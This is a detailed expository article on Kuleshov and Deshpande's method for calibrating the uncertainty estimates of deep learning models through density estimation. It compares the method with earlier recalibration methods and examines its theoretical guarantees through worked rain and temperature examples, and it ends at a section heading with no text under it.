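# Kuleshov and Deshpande's "Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation"

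## Calibration and sharpness before the paper, 2007 to 2019

A machine-learning model that predicts a quantity can output a probability distribution instead of a single best guess. In *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022) argue that these distributions are usually unreliable after training, so that an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time typically does not. They propose fitting a second, much smaller model to the outputs of the first, and claim that this achieves a strong form of reliability without sacrificing overall performance.

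### Calibrated, and sharp as well

In this literature, a forecast is a probability distribution over an outcome not yet known. For whether it will rain tomorrow, a single probability is enough. For a temperature, the forecast is a curve, which is convenient to describe by its quantiles. According to the forecast, the temperature has a 90% chance of being at or below the 0.9-quantile. F denotes the forecast, F(y) the probability it gives to outcomes up to y, and F⁻¹(p) its p-quantile.

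Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. For temperatures and other continuous quantities, the most common version is quantile calibration, which requires outcomes to fall below the forecast's p-quantile a fraction p of the time, for every p. In symbols, P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and the probability is taken over all cases together. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, measured for example by the width of their intervals or by their variance. It depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes.

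Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed the principle that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough. At each of 10,000 steps, they drew a random number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, and then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ with standard deviation 1. The ideal forecaster knew μ and issued exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and issued the long-run distribution of outcomes. Two others knew μ but distorted it in different ways. The usual calibration check could not distinguish the four forecasters, whose 90% intervals all contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of the outcomes. The intervals differed in sharpness, with an average width of 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, 4.65 for the climatological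 one, and 3.62 and 3.68 for the other two.

Rain forecasts illustrate the trade-off. Suppose half of all days have a 10% chance of rain and the other half have a 50% chance, so it rains on 30% of days overall. One forecaster always says 30%. A second can tell the two kinds of day apart and says 10% or 50%. A third can also tell them apart but says 0% or 60% to sound more decisive.

We can rank the forecasters by their Brier loss, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. On the drier days, the third forecaster says "0%". The loss is 1 on the one day in ten when it rains and 0 on the others, so it averages 0.10. On the wetter days, the forecaster says "60%". The loss is 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it does not, which averages 0.26. The average over all days is 0.18.

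| Forecasts on drier and wetter days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% and 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0% and 60% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has the worst loss. The third is the sharpest and still loses to the second.

The two middle columns come from a decomposition that meteorologists worked out decades ago. If we group the days by the forecaster's stated probability and let q be the frequency of rain within a group, the calibration part is the average squared difference between the stated probability and q. The refinement part is the average of q(1 − q), the uncertainty that remains once we know which group a day belongs to. Refinement therefore depends only on how well the forecaster has sorted the days, not on the probabilities assigned to the groups. The third forecaster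 sorts the days exactly as well as the second but states the wrong probabilities. Changing "0%" to "10%" and "60%" to "50%" would remove the 0.01 calibration error without changing the refinement. Recalibration does this kind of relabelling, so it cannot help the first forecaster, who has not sorted the days at all.

Kuleshov and Deshpande further split refinement into an irreducible term minus a sharpness term. The irreducible term is 0.21, the overall uncertainty of rain, and sorting the days reduces it by 0.04. They measure sharpness after correcting the forecasts' stated probabilities, so the third forecaster gets no credit for overconfidence.

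The Brier loss is one of a family of proper losses. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution, so a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting the probabilities. Another proper loss is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A third, important to the 2022 paper, is the check score, also called pinball loss, which evaluates one quantile at a time. If q is the 0.9-quantile of a forecast, the loss is 0.9 × (y − q) for an outcome y above q and 0.1 × (q − y) for an outcome below it. Because outcomes above q are weighted nine times as heavily, the expected loss is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below q. Averaging the score over many levels gives a loss for the whole forecast. All these losses split into calibration and refinement in the same way.

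### Relabelling the quantiles: the 2018 method

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extended recalibration to models that predict continuous quantities. They were inspired by Platt scaling, a standard correction that turns a classifier's raw score into a probability by passing it through a fitted S-shaped curve. Their method leaves the trained base model H unchanged and fits a small recalibrator R on top. This requires a calibration set of cases with known forecasts and outcomes.

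1. For each case, compute F(y), the quantile level at which the outcome fell. An outcome at the forecast's median has level 0.5, and one far out in the upper tail might have level 0.98.
2. For each of these levels, count the share of cases that came in at that level or lower. Under quantile calibration the share below level p is p. An overconfident model produces too many levels near 0 and 1.
3. Fit an increasing curve R through the pairs of level and share. The three researchers recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down and assumes nothing else about its shape.
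4. For a new forecast, replace F(y) by R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes lay below the original 95% quantile, the corrected forecast treats that point as its 80% quantile. Its new 95% quantile lies further out, where the curve reaches 0.95. Given enough independent cases from the same source, the corrected forecast is certain to be quantile calibrated, regardless of how good the base model is.

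Kuleshov and colleagues point out that the method is general enough to work even on a model that outputs only a point prediction. Counting how often outcomes land at each distance from the prediction gives calibrated intervals, but these have the same width everywhere, so they can't be used to identify which predictions are less certain. The researchers also admit that correcting an overconfident model can make its forecasts less sharp. They describe their approach as reversing the 2007 principle, because it takes a finished model and maximises its calibration.

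The experiments measured calibration error as the sum of squared gaps between quantile levels and observed frequencies. On eight small public UCI datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples, the team held out a quarter of the data for testing and averaged over five random splits. For a neural network with approximate Bayesian uncertainty, the error fell on all eight. On "auto" it fell from 0.205 to 0.017, compared with 0.103 for concrete dropout and 0.242 for deep ensembles, two rival techniques. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six datasets and rose slightly on "mpg" (0.053 to 0.057) and "bank" (0.073 to 0.083). In a larger test, estimating the depth of each pixel in photographs, the error fell from 0.0550 to 0.0241.

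The last experiment tested whether better probabilities lead to better decisions. A simulated shop manager ordered a perishable item for four grocery stores, using a network's demand forecasts to plan 14 days ahead. Sales were based on real records, and unsold stock spoiled after five days. Average profit was $61,690 with recalibrated forecasts, 1.3% more than with a deep ensemble ($60,894) and 2.7% more than with concrete dropout ($60,082). This result is suggestive at most, because the experiment covered only one product and the published comparison doesn't include the same network without recalibration.

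The paper advises fitting the recalibrator on separate data, because a model tends to look better on cases it has trained on, but the team fit it on the training set in their experiments. They reported no significant overfitting, and the error figures come from held-out test data. Still, fitting it on the training set may partly explain why two of the linear models got worse.

### When only the average is right

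The deeper problem is that quantile calibration is defined over all cases pooled together. Suppose the forecasts and the true outcome distributions are all normal and centred on 0. In half the cases, the forecast and true standard deviations are both 1. In the other half, the forecast standard deviation is 2 but the true one is 4. Before any correction, the 90% intervals are about ±1.6 in the first half, where they cover 90% of outcomes, and ±3.3 in the second, where they cover 59%.

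Quantile recalibration pools the levels from both halves and fits one curve. To reach 90% coverage overall, the intervals must extend about 2.6 forecast standard deviations on either side, to ±2.6 in the first half and ±5.2 in the second. These cover 99% and 81% of outcomes respectively, which averages to 90%, so the forecasts pass the calibration test. But the intervals are now too wide in the first half, which was already calibrated, and still too narrow in the second, though better than before. The correct intervals are ±1.6 and ±6.6, and no single relabelling of quantiles can produce both, because it has to treat narrow and wide forecasts alike.

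The recalibrated forecasts are sharper than the true distributions, with an average variance of 6.25 compared with 8.5. Someone who looked for the sharpest forecasts subject to quantile calibration would therefore prefer these wrong forecasts to the true distributions. Gneiting and colleagues built a counterexample of this form in 2007. They conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast, but they knew that quantile calibration alone was too weak a condition to make the conjecture true.

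Machine-learning researchers soon raised a similar complaint about the 2018 definition. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) points out that uncertainty estimates can count as perfectly calibrated even if they have no relation to the real uncertainty. For example, if you draw the width of each forecast at random and then run the four steps above, the pooled frequencies will still be correct.

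### Distribution calibration, alias auto-calibration

Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, fix this by no longer pooling cases with different forecasts. They require that among all cases that receive the same forecast, the outcomes are distributed as that forecast says. In symbols, P(Y ≤ y | the forecast is F) = F(y), for every y and every F. They call this distribution calibration. In the two-group example, the outcomes of the cases with a forecast standard deviation of 2 must have a standard deviation of 2, regardless of the outcomes in the other half.

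Distribution calibration implies quantile calibration. All cases that share a forecast F also share its p-quantile, and by assumption a fraction p of their outcomes falls below it. This holds for every forecast, so the fraction across all cases is also p. The reverse fails because the overall fraction can be right when the fractions for individual forecasts are wrong. For example, if 99% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile for one forecast and 81% do for another, equally common forecast, the average is still 90%.

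Sharpness still matters under the stronger property. In the rain example, always forecasting 30% satisfies that property, because all the days fall into one group and it rains on 30% of them.

Song and colleagues presented the concept as novel. It was new to most of machine learning, perhaps, though Song, Kull and Flach (2018), in *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression*, had already written down the same condition a year earlier. Statisticians had it well before that. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, a seven-page comment by an economist at Novosibirsk State University, defines a forecast as auto-calibrated if it equals the distribution of the outcome given the forecast itself, which is the identical property. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, a review of the whole tangle of definitions, credit the notion to him. The theorem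 has an older relative as well: Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, list it beside a result that Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan published in 2013. (A warning for anyone who goes to these sources: statisticians call quantile calibration "probabilistic calibration", and Resin and colleagues use "quantile calibration" for a stricter condition.)

Tsyplakov also used the property to show that the 2007 conjecture is true if "calibration" means auto-calibration. In the rain example, the forecaster who says 10% or 50% would expect a loss of 0.17 if those probabilities were true, which matches the actual loss. The forecaster who says 0% or 60% would expect 0.12 but gets 0.18. For an auto-calibrated forecaster, the expected and actual losses are always equal. The expected loss is computed from the forecasts alone and measures their sharpness. So the sharpest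 auto-calibrated forecaster also has the lowest loss of the auto-calibrated forecasters, and no forecast based on the same information has a lower loss than the ideal one.

Statisticians lacked an easy way to check auto-calibration for continuous outcomes, let alone enforce it. Resin and colleagues call it "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in this setting. A model that outputs a mean and a variance may never output the same pair twice, leaving only one outcome to judge an entire distribution by. Checking is fairly easy for yes-or-no outcomes such as rain, because each forecast is one number and similar numbers recur.

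Song and colleagues addressed this problem by sharing information between cases with similar forecasts. Their method, GP-Beta, relabels quantiles as the 2018 method does, but with a different curve for each forecast. Each curve has three adjustable parameters, which can shift a distribution, widen or narrow it, or skew it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, predicts these parameters from the forecast's mean and variance. On 360 artificial points scattered around two different straight lines, ordinary regression could produce only a single-peaked distribution between the lines, while GP-Beta recovered the two peaks. Isotonic relabelling changed almost nothing, because the regression was already close to quantile calibrated.

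The gains varied more on six real datasets with four kinds of base model. With a neural network on the "Airfoil" data, the logarithmic loss fell from 5.96 to about 3.7, while isotonic relabelling gave 5.04. With ordinary regression on the "Energy" data, isotonic relabelling did better, with a loss of 5.37 against 5.44 at best. With a Gaussian process on the "Diabetes" data, the loss stayed at 5.43.

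GP-Beta's main drawback is its complexity. Its equations have no exact solution, so training relies on random sampling and a variational approximation, which uses the closest solution from a simpler family. A small set of stand-in points keeps the computation manageable, but part of the training computation grows with the cube of their number. The published version also takes a mean and a variance as its input, which suits bell-shaped forecasts better than others. Kuleshov and Deshpande cite the variational approximation as one reason for wanting a simpler method.

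## The 2022 method, step by step

An ideal recalibrator would replace each forecast F with the distribution of outcomes across all the cases in which the base model H issued F. The recalibrated model would then be distribution calibrated. Kuleshov and Deshpande write this recalibrator as R(F) = P(Y | H(X) = F), where X is the base model's input and Y is the outcome. For the overconfident rain forecaster, it turns "0%" into 10% and "60%" into 50%. If it maps two forecasts to the same distribution G, the model is still calibrated, because outcomes that follow G in each of two groups also follow G when we merge the groups.

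Recalibration is then a problem of density estimation, which means learning a distribution from samples. Density estimation needs far more samples as the number of quantities to condition on grows. The base model's input might be an image with thousands of pixels, whereas a bell-shaped forecast has only a mean and a variance, so recalibration should be much easier than learning a distribution from the original input. But R receives only the forecast, so two patients with the same forecast get the same corrected forecast, even if one of them is at greater risk.

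### Features and a loss

A recalibrator takes numbers as input, but a forecast F is a whole curve, so Kuleshov and Deshpande summarise it by a short list of features, φ(F). For a normal distribution, the mean and variance are enough. For other shapes, they use some of the forecast's quantiles. Quantiles also work for ensembles and Bayesian networks that can only produce random draws from their forecasts, because they can be estimated from the sorted draws. In classification, the features are the class probabilities.

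Features can lose information. Two forecasts with different tails may share the same nine quantiles, and R then returns the same distribution for both. This reduces sharpness but not calibration, because R can still learn the distribution of outcomes among all the cases with those features. If the only feature were a constant, R would give every case the long-run distribution of outcomes, like the climatological forecaster.

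To fit R, we can't simply tabulate the outcomes for each forecast, since most forecasts occur only once. Kuleshov and Deshpande instead choose the R with the lowest total proper loss on the calibration set. If the number of cases m is large, the average loss is close to its expected value:

(1/m) Σ L(R(Fᵢ), yᵢ) ≈ E_F [ E_{Y|F} [ L(R(F), Y) ] ]

The right-hand side averages the loss in two stages, first over the outcomes that can follow a given forecast F, then over all forecasts. The first, inner average compares a single distribution R(F) with outcomes drawn from P(Y | F). By the definition of a proper loss, this average is lowest when R(F) equals P(Y | F). Since R can output a different distribution for each F, it can minimise every inner average at once, which also minimises the total.

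On the days when the rain forecaster predicted a 0% chance of rain, it rained 10% of the time. If the recalibrator replaces 0% with a probability r, its expected Brier loss on those days is 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r². This is 0.10 at r = 0, 0.09 at r = 0.1 and 0.13 at r = 0.3. Minimising the loss therefore leads to 10%, without anyone calculating the frequency of rain.

The argument needs a loss without ties. The check score at the 0.9 level alone is unsuitable because it gives the same score to any two distributions with the same 0.9-quantile. The log loss and the check score averaged over all levels have no such ties.

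The general algorithm has two steps:

1. Run H on every case in the calibration set, and record the features φ(H(x)) together with the outcome y.
2. Fit R to these pairs by minimising the sum of the losses L(R(φ), y).

For a new case, we compute the base model's forecast, extract its features and feed them to R. If R is smooth, it gives similar outputs for similar features, so it in effect pools the outcomes of cases with nearly the same forecast. GP-Beta handles the shortage of repeated forecasts in the same way.

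### The version for continuous outcomes

For regression, Kuleshov and Deshpande represent the corrected distribution by its quantiles, which make it easy to compute intervals. They use quantile function regression, from *Autoregressive Quantile Flows for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Si, Bishop and Kuleshov, 2021). The network takes the quantile level τ as an input, so a single network covers every quantile. R(τ; φ), which Kuleshov and Deshpande sometimes write as R⁻¹, is the network's estimate of the τ-quantile for a forecast with features φ. The recalibrator gets only these features, whereas Si and colleagues gave their network the original inputs.

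In the experiments, the features are the forecast's nine quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9. These and τ go into a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each, which has fewer than a thousand adjustable weights. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a case from the calibration set, with features φ and outcome y.
2. Draw a level τ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Compute q = R(τ; φ) and its check score, which is τ(y − q) if the outcome is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.
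4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

Suppose that ten days share a forecast and their temperatures turn out to be 11, 12 and so on up to 20 degrees. At τ = 0.9, the network currently outputs 17. Three days were warmer than that, by 1, 2 and 3 degrees, which adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to the total score. Six were colder, by 1 to 6 degrees, which adds 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. The average score over the ten days is therefore 0.75. An output of 22 would be too high for all ten days and would score 0.65. An output of 19.5 would score 0.45, the lowest possible. Raising the output slightly adds 0.1 times the increase to the total for each day below it and subtracts 0.9 times the increase for each day above it. The two balance when nine days lie below the output for every one above, as they should for a 0.9-quantile.

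Si and colleagues show that averaging the check score over all levels is equivalent to another popular loss, the continuous ranked probability score. This score squares the gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, then adds up the squared gaps over all values. The two losses differ only by a constant factor and a constant term, so the same forecasts score best under both.

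A higher level τ should always give a higher quantile, but the ordinary fully connected network that Kuleshov and Deshpande describe doesn't guarantee this. It could output a 0.8-quantile above its 0.9-quantile. Si and colleagues call for functions that always increase with τ, such as networks with only positive weights.

### The version for classes

In classification, the recalibrator takes in the base model's class probabilities and outputs corrected ones. Training minimises the log loss, which is minus the log of the probability the recalibrator gives to the correct class. Most classifiers are trained this way, so standard software can train the recalibrator.

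Because R takes the whole list of probabilities, it can correct errors that a common weaker definition of calibration misses. That definition, which Song and colleagues mention as an alternative, only compares the highest probability with how often the top class is right. Suppose a classifier often gives three diagnoses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, but the true frequencies in those cases are 70%, 10% and 20%. These predictions meet the weaker definition, even though the third diagnosis is twice as common as predicted. With enough data, R would learn to swap the last two probabilities.

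### The two groups again

In the two-group example, the forecasts had the correct standard deviation of 1 in the first half, but 2 instead of 4 in the second. The new recalibrator receives different features for the two halves, such as a 0.9-quantile of about 1.3 in the first and 2.6 in the second. With enough data, it learns a separate distribution for each half. The 90% interval from R(0.05; φ) to R(0.95; φ) is then about ±1.6 in the first half and ±6.6 in the second, and it covers 90% of the outcomes in each.

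These intervals are wider on average than those of the 2018 method, with a mean width of 8.2 compared with 7.8. The opening illustration in Kuleshov and Deshpande's paper shows the opposite. In it, a network's 90% intervals miss half the points in a time series. Quantile recalibration replaces them all with the network's 99% intervals. The new method expands only the wide ones, and the caption describes the resulting intervals as narrower.

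Both can happen, depending on how overconfident the wide forecasts are. If we change the true standard deviation in the second half from 4 to 8, the order reverses:

| True standard deviation in second half | Method | Interval and coverage, first half | Interval and coverage, second half | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2018 | ±2.6, 99% | ±5.2, 81% | 7.8 |
| 4 | 2022 | ±1.6, 90% | ±6.6, 90% | 8.2 |
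| 8 | 2018 | ±5.1, over 99.9% | ±10.3, 80% | 15.4 |
| 8 | 2022 | ±1.6, 90% | ±13.2, 90% | 14.8 |

The 2018 method's intervals are too wide in the first half, where they cover too many outcomes, and too narrow in the second, where they cover too few. At 4, the width saved in the second half is more than the excess in the first. At 8, the excess is larger, and at about 6 the two cancel out.

Average width is therefore a poor way to choose between the two methods. The check score ranks the better method first even when its intervals are wider. With a true standard deviation of 4, the expected score at the 0.95 level is 0.26 for the new method and 0.29 for the old one. Both methods give different forecasts for the two halves, so they have the same refinement, and the whole difference in score is due to calibration error. Kuleshov and Deshpande recommend judging overall performance by a proper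 loss. They accept the variance of the forecasts as a rough measure of sharpness, but note that it normally isn't a component of a proper loss.

### Compared with the 2018 and 2019 methods

Both of Kuleshov's methods leave the base model unchanged and fit a small model on top, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | 2018 method | 2022 method for regression |
|---|---|---|
| What R conditions on | Only a quantile level p | Features of the whole forecast |
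| What R estimates | P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)), pooled over all cases | The distribution of Y for each forecast |
| Loss | Squared error between the curve and the observed shares | Check score at random levels |
| Model | One increasing curve, from isotonic regression | Small neural network |
| Data for fitting R | The base model's training set, though the paper advises separate data | Held-out cases |

The 2022 network outputs new quantiles instead of relabelling the old ones, so it can also move a forecast's centre. Suppose a weather model is accurate on cold days but forecasts hot days three degrees too low. The network can raise the hot forecasts by three degrees and leave the cold ones unchanged, which a single relabelling curve can't do.

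This flexibility makes the network harder to fit. The 2018 method uses every case to learn one curve, while the 2022 recalibrator must learn how that curve changes with nine features. In a calibration set of 500 cases, for example, only about 25 outcomes should lie above their true 0.95-quantiles, spread over all the different forecasts. Kuleshov and Deshpande report no significant overfitting.

GP-Beta, the 2019 method, is a special case of the general algorithm. Its features are the forecast's mean and variance, and its loss is the log loss. Its recalibrator uses a Gaussian process to predict three parameters, a, b and c, and then replaces F(y) with S(a ln F(y) − b ln(1 − F(y)) + c), where S is the logistic function. The output depends only on the features, even though the formula uses the original curve F, because the forecast is a normal distribution and its mean and variance fully determine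 F.

The design matches exactly, but the training matches less closely. Song and colleagues optimised a bound on the log loss instead of the loss itself, and fitted GP-Beta on the same data as the base model. Kuleshov and Deshpande's choices of network and loss make the bound unnecessary, because ordinary gradient descent can minimise the check score directly. GP-Beta has the advantage of a sensible default. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula returns F unchanged, and Song and colleagues set up the Gaussian process to start near those values. An ordinary network has no such default, so it needs calibration data even to reproduce a forecast that was already right.

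### From preprint to code library

Kuleshov and Deshpande posted the first version in December 2021, seven months before they presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The preprint already contained the recalibrator with nine quantiles and a random τ, but it also proposed a general principle for training models, which they named "calibrated risk minimization". A model should have the lowest possible expected proper loss, subject to a calibration error of zero:

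minimise E[L(H(X), Y)] over H, subject to E[L_c(H(X), Q)] = 0

Here L_c is the calibration part of the loss, and Q is the true distribution of outcomes given the forecast. When L_c is zero, only refinement remains, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising sharpness. This turns the 2007 principle of Gneiting and his colleagues, to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, into an optimisation problem. The conference paper keeps this aim but emphasises recalibration as a way to achieve it.

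That emphasis suits the method better, because the principle calls for a search over all possible base models H, while the algorithm corrects one trained model. With enough data, the result is the best forecast possible from that model's features, but a different base model might have sorted the cases better. The calibration constraint matters only when the choice of models is limited. If H could be any function, the true distribution of Y given X would have the lowest loss, and it is already calibrated.

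Kuleshov and Deshpande announced a code library, DistCal, when they revised the preprint in May 2025. It builds on TorchUQ, a larger collection of tools for measuring and correcting uncertainty, and provides one calibrator for classes and another for continuous outcomes. Its regression example fits a Bayesian linear model to California house prices, setting aside 20% of the data for calibration and another 20% for testing. The code converts each forecast's mean and standard deviation into 20 quantiles, whereas the paper used nine. It then trains the calibrator for ten passes over the calibration set and compares average check scores at 19 levels before and after recalibration. The classification example recalibrates a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. The library has the same name as the code for Song and colleagues' 2019 method.

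## What the guarantees establish

*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Simple Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2021), the preprint of the 2022 paper, proves that a recalibrated model is nearly calibrated and that its expected loss is at most slightly higher than the base model's. Both proofs assume something about how well the recalibrator learns. They take only a few lines from there, so the guarantees depend almost entirely on whether that one assumption holds.

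### One assumption, two results

Let B be the ideal recalibrator from the previous section, which has the lowest expected proper loss of any function of the forecast. The assumption is that, with high probability, the fitted recalibrator R comes within a small margin δ of this ideal:

E[L(R(H(X)), Y)] < E[L(B(H(X)), Y)] + δ

The loss of R is its calibration error plus its refinement. The refinement can exceed the loss of B, because R may give the same output for forecasts that called for different ones. Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, who published this finer split in 2015, call the difference the group loss. So:

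loss of R − loss of B = calibration error + group loss

The left-hand side is below δ by assumption. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the calibration error is also below δ.

The rain forecaster who says 0% or 60%, when the true frequencies are 10% and 50%, shows how the two terms behave:

| Recalibrator's output for "0%" and "60%" | Calibration error | Group loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
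| 10% and 50% (ideal) | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 12% and 46% | 0.001 | 0 | 0.171 |
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 35% and 35% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.2125 |

A constant forecast of 30% is perfectly calibrated but violates the assumption for any δ below 0.04. The assumption therefore requires more than calibration, and that additional requirement protects performance.

The second result bounds regret, the amount by which recalibration raises the loss. Leaving every forecast unchanged is one possible function of the forecast, so B does at least as well as the base model H. Since R is within δ of B, any increase in loss from H to R is less than δ. The gap between H and B equals the calibration error of H, which is 0.01 in the rain example, so recalibration is certain to lower the loss if δ is smaller than that. If H was already calibrated, recalibration can't lower the loss and may raise it, though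 by less than δ.

A small δ guarantees less than it appears to, because the calibration error under the Brier loss is an average squared gap. With δ = 0.01, the typical gap can be 10 percentage points, or one forecast in 25 can be off by 50 points if all the others are exact.

For the results to improve with more data, δ has to shrink to zero as the calibration set grows. The paper writes δ = o(m), which in standard notation means only that δ grows more slowly than m. That would allow δ = √m, which would make both results worthless. The o(m) is surely a slip for o(1), since the paper also describes δ as a bound that decreases with the amount of data.

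### How low is the dimension?

The preprint describes recalibration as density estimation, usually in "a small number of dimensions (one or two)". How fast δ can shrink depends heavily on the number of dimensions.

Kernel density estimation, a standard method, estimates the density at a point by counting the samples in a window around it. A narrow window contains few samples, so the estimate is noisy, and a wide one blurs the density's shape. In d dimensions, with a window of width h, the squared error from blurring grows like h⁴ for a reasonably smooth density, while the error from noise is proportional to 1/(m hᵈ). The best compromise gives a squared error of roughly m^(−4/(4+d)). With constants ignored, this comes to:

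| Dimensions | Example | Error at m = 500 | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 0.007 | 2.4 times as much |
| 2 | One feature and a continuous outcome | 0.016 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | Mean, variance and outcome | 0.029 | 3.4 times |
| 10 | Nine quantiles and outcome | 0.17 | 11 times |

Kuleshov and Deshpande used nine quantiles and no more than 500 calibration cases in their regression experiments. Taken at face value, this setup corresponds to the last row of the table. Reducing the error in that row to 0.029, the value in the row above, would take about 250,000 cases.

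Taken at face value, the guarantee is too pessimistic for many models. Bell-shaped forecasts vary only in their mean and variance, which determine all nine quantiles, so the problem effectively has three dimensions. A method that pools nearby forecasts benefits automatically, because forecasts with similar means and variances have similar quantiles. Other models benefit less. For example, an ensemble that averages five different bell curves can vary in ten ways.

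The preprint gave one concrete rate, δ = o(m^(−2/3)) for kernel density estimation with the log loss, and cited a textbook by Larry Wasserman for it. That exponent is for two dimensions, so the rate covers one feature and the outcome, but not nine features. Applying the textbook result to the log loss also needs an argument, because the usual rate is for squared error, whereas the log loss grows without limit as the estimated probability of what then happens approaches zero. The 2025 revision omits the rate.

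### Many classes

In classification with k classes, a forecast consists of k probabilities that add up to 1. This leaves k − 1 free numbers, and there is no assumed shape, such as a Gaussian, that would reduce them to fewer parameters.

Calibration takes few samples when each forecast is a single probability. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) puts the number at roughly 1/ε² for an average error of ε, or about 400 for an error of 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. With k classes, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) that the number of samples needed just to distinguish a perfectly distribution-calibrated classifier from one that is far from it grows exponentially with k. They show that this growth is still exponential when the test checks only for errors that vary gradually from one forecast to the next.

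A natural response is to settle for less, and calibrate each class separately. Gopalan and colleagues object that the resulting probabilities can't safely be added together. Take a classifier that issues four forecasts equally often:

| Forecast for cat and dog | True frequencies | Forecast for "cat or dog" | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 30% and 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% and 40% | 10% and 50% | 60% | 60% |
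| 40% and 20% | 50% and 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% and 40% | 30% and 30% | 80% | 60% |

When the classifier gives a 20% probability of a cat, the picture shows a cat 20% of the time on average, and the same holds for 40% forecasts and for dogs. But its combined forecast for a cat or a dog ranges from 40% to 80%, while the true probability stays constant.

Their own compromise, projected smooth calibration, requires the summed probability for every subset of classes to be close to a calibrated forecast. Checking this to within α takes about k^(1/α) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, where k is the number of classes. This is polynomial in k for any fixed α, but it grows steeply as α shrinks.

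Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓₚ Error*, changed how the errors are combined. They sort forecasts into bins and weight each bin's error by how often the bin occurs. Summing these errors again requires exponentially many samples in the number of classes. If they raise each error to a power p above 1 before summing, rare bins hardly count, and the number of samples depends only logarithmically on the number of classes. For an error of 0.1, the leading term is about 40,000 samples at p = 2, and about 100 if only the worst bin counts. Their algorithm corrects an existing classifier and keeps its squared error almost unchanged. It therefore achieves both of Kuleshov and Deshpande's goals, but under a weaker notion of calibration, which a classifier could satisfy while being wrong on many rare forecasts.

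Forecasting from scratch is easier than correcting a given model, since the forecaster doesn't have to preserve anything. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) gives a strategy for issuing forecasts one at a time against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. For any fixed accuracy, the strategy needs a number of rounds polynomial in the number of classes. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) notes that even in this easier setting, no method can guarantee calibration in a number of rounds polynomial in both the number of classes and the accuracy.

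These are worst-case results, but a real classifier often puts nearly all its probability on two or three classes. The image datasets in Kuleshov and Deshpande's experiments have ten classes each, so exponential growth in k may still be manageable there. With a thousand classes, their assumption would be believable only if the forecasts had some special structure.

### Lost information and lost sharpness

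The proofs treat R as a function of the whole forecast, but in practice it receives only features such as nine quantiles. R can still produce calibrated forecasts from these features. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it equals the expected outcome given some function of the input. That function can be anything, including a few features of a forecast.

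The regret result is less robust, because R can leave a forecast unchanged only if the features determine the forecast. Suppose the forecaster correctly predicts 10% or 50%, and the recalibrator's only feature is a constant. The recalibrator then always outputs 30%, and the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.21 however much data there is. Merging continuous forecasts that differ only in their tails can also permanently increase the loss.

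The check score averaged over the levels 0.1 to 0.9 depends only on those nine quantiles, which R can reproduce. Kuleshov and Deshpande evaluate their regression models with this score, so the missing tails can't worsen their results, but the missing tails could be a problem for someone who needs a 99% interval.

The paper's title describes the uncertainties as sharp as well as calibrated, but Kuleshov and Deshpande remark that recalibration will probably make forecasts less sharp, and that it preserves the proper loss instead. Whether forecasts stay sharp depends on how sharpness is defined. If it means narrow forecasts, an overconfident model has to lose some sharpness to become calibrated. When the rain forecaster moves from 0% and 60% to 10% and 50%, the average variance of the forecasts rises from 0.12 to 0.17, even though the loss falls.

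If we instead measure sharpness after correcting the stated probabilities, as the decomposition of the loss does, recalibration cannot increase sharpness and can reduce it only by the group loss, which is below δ. The title is accurate in that sense, but "as sharp as before" would describe the result better than "sharp".

### Can anyone verify the assumption?

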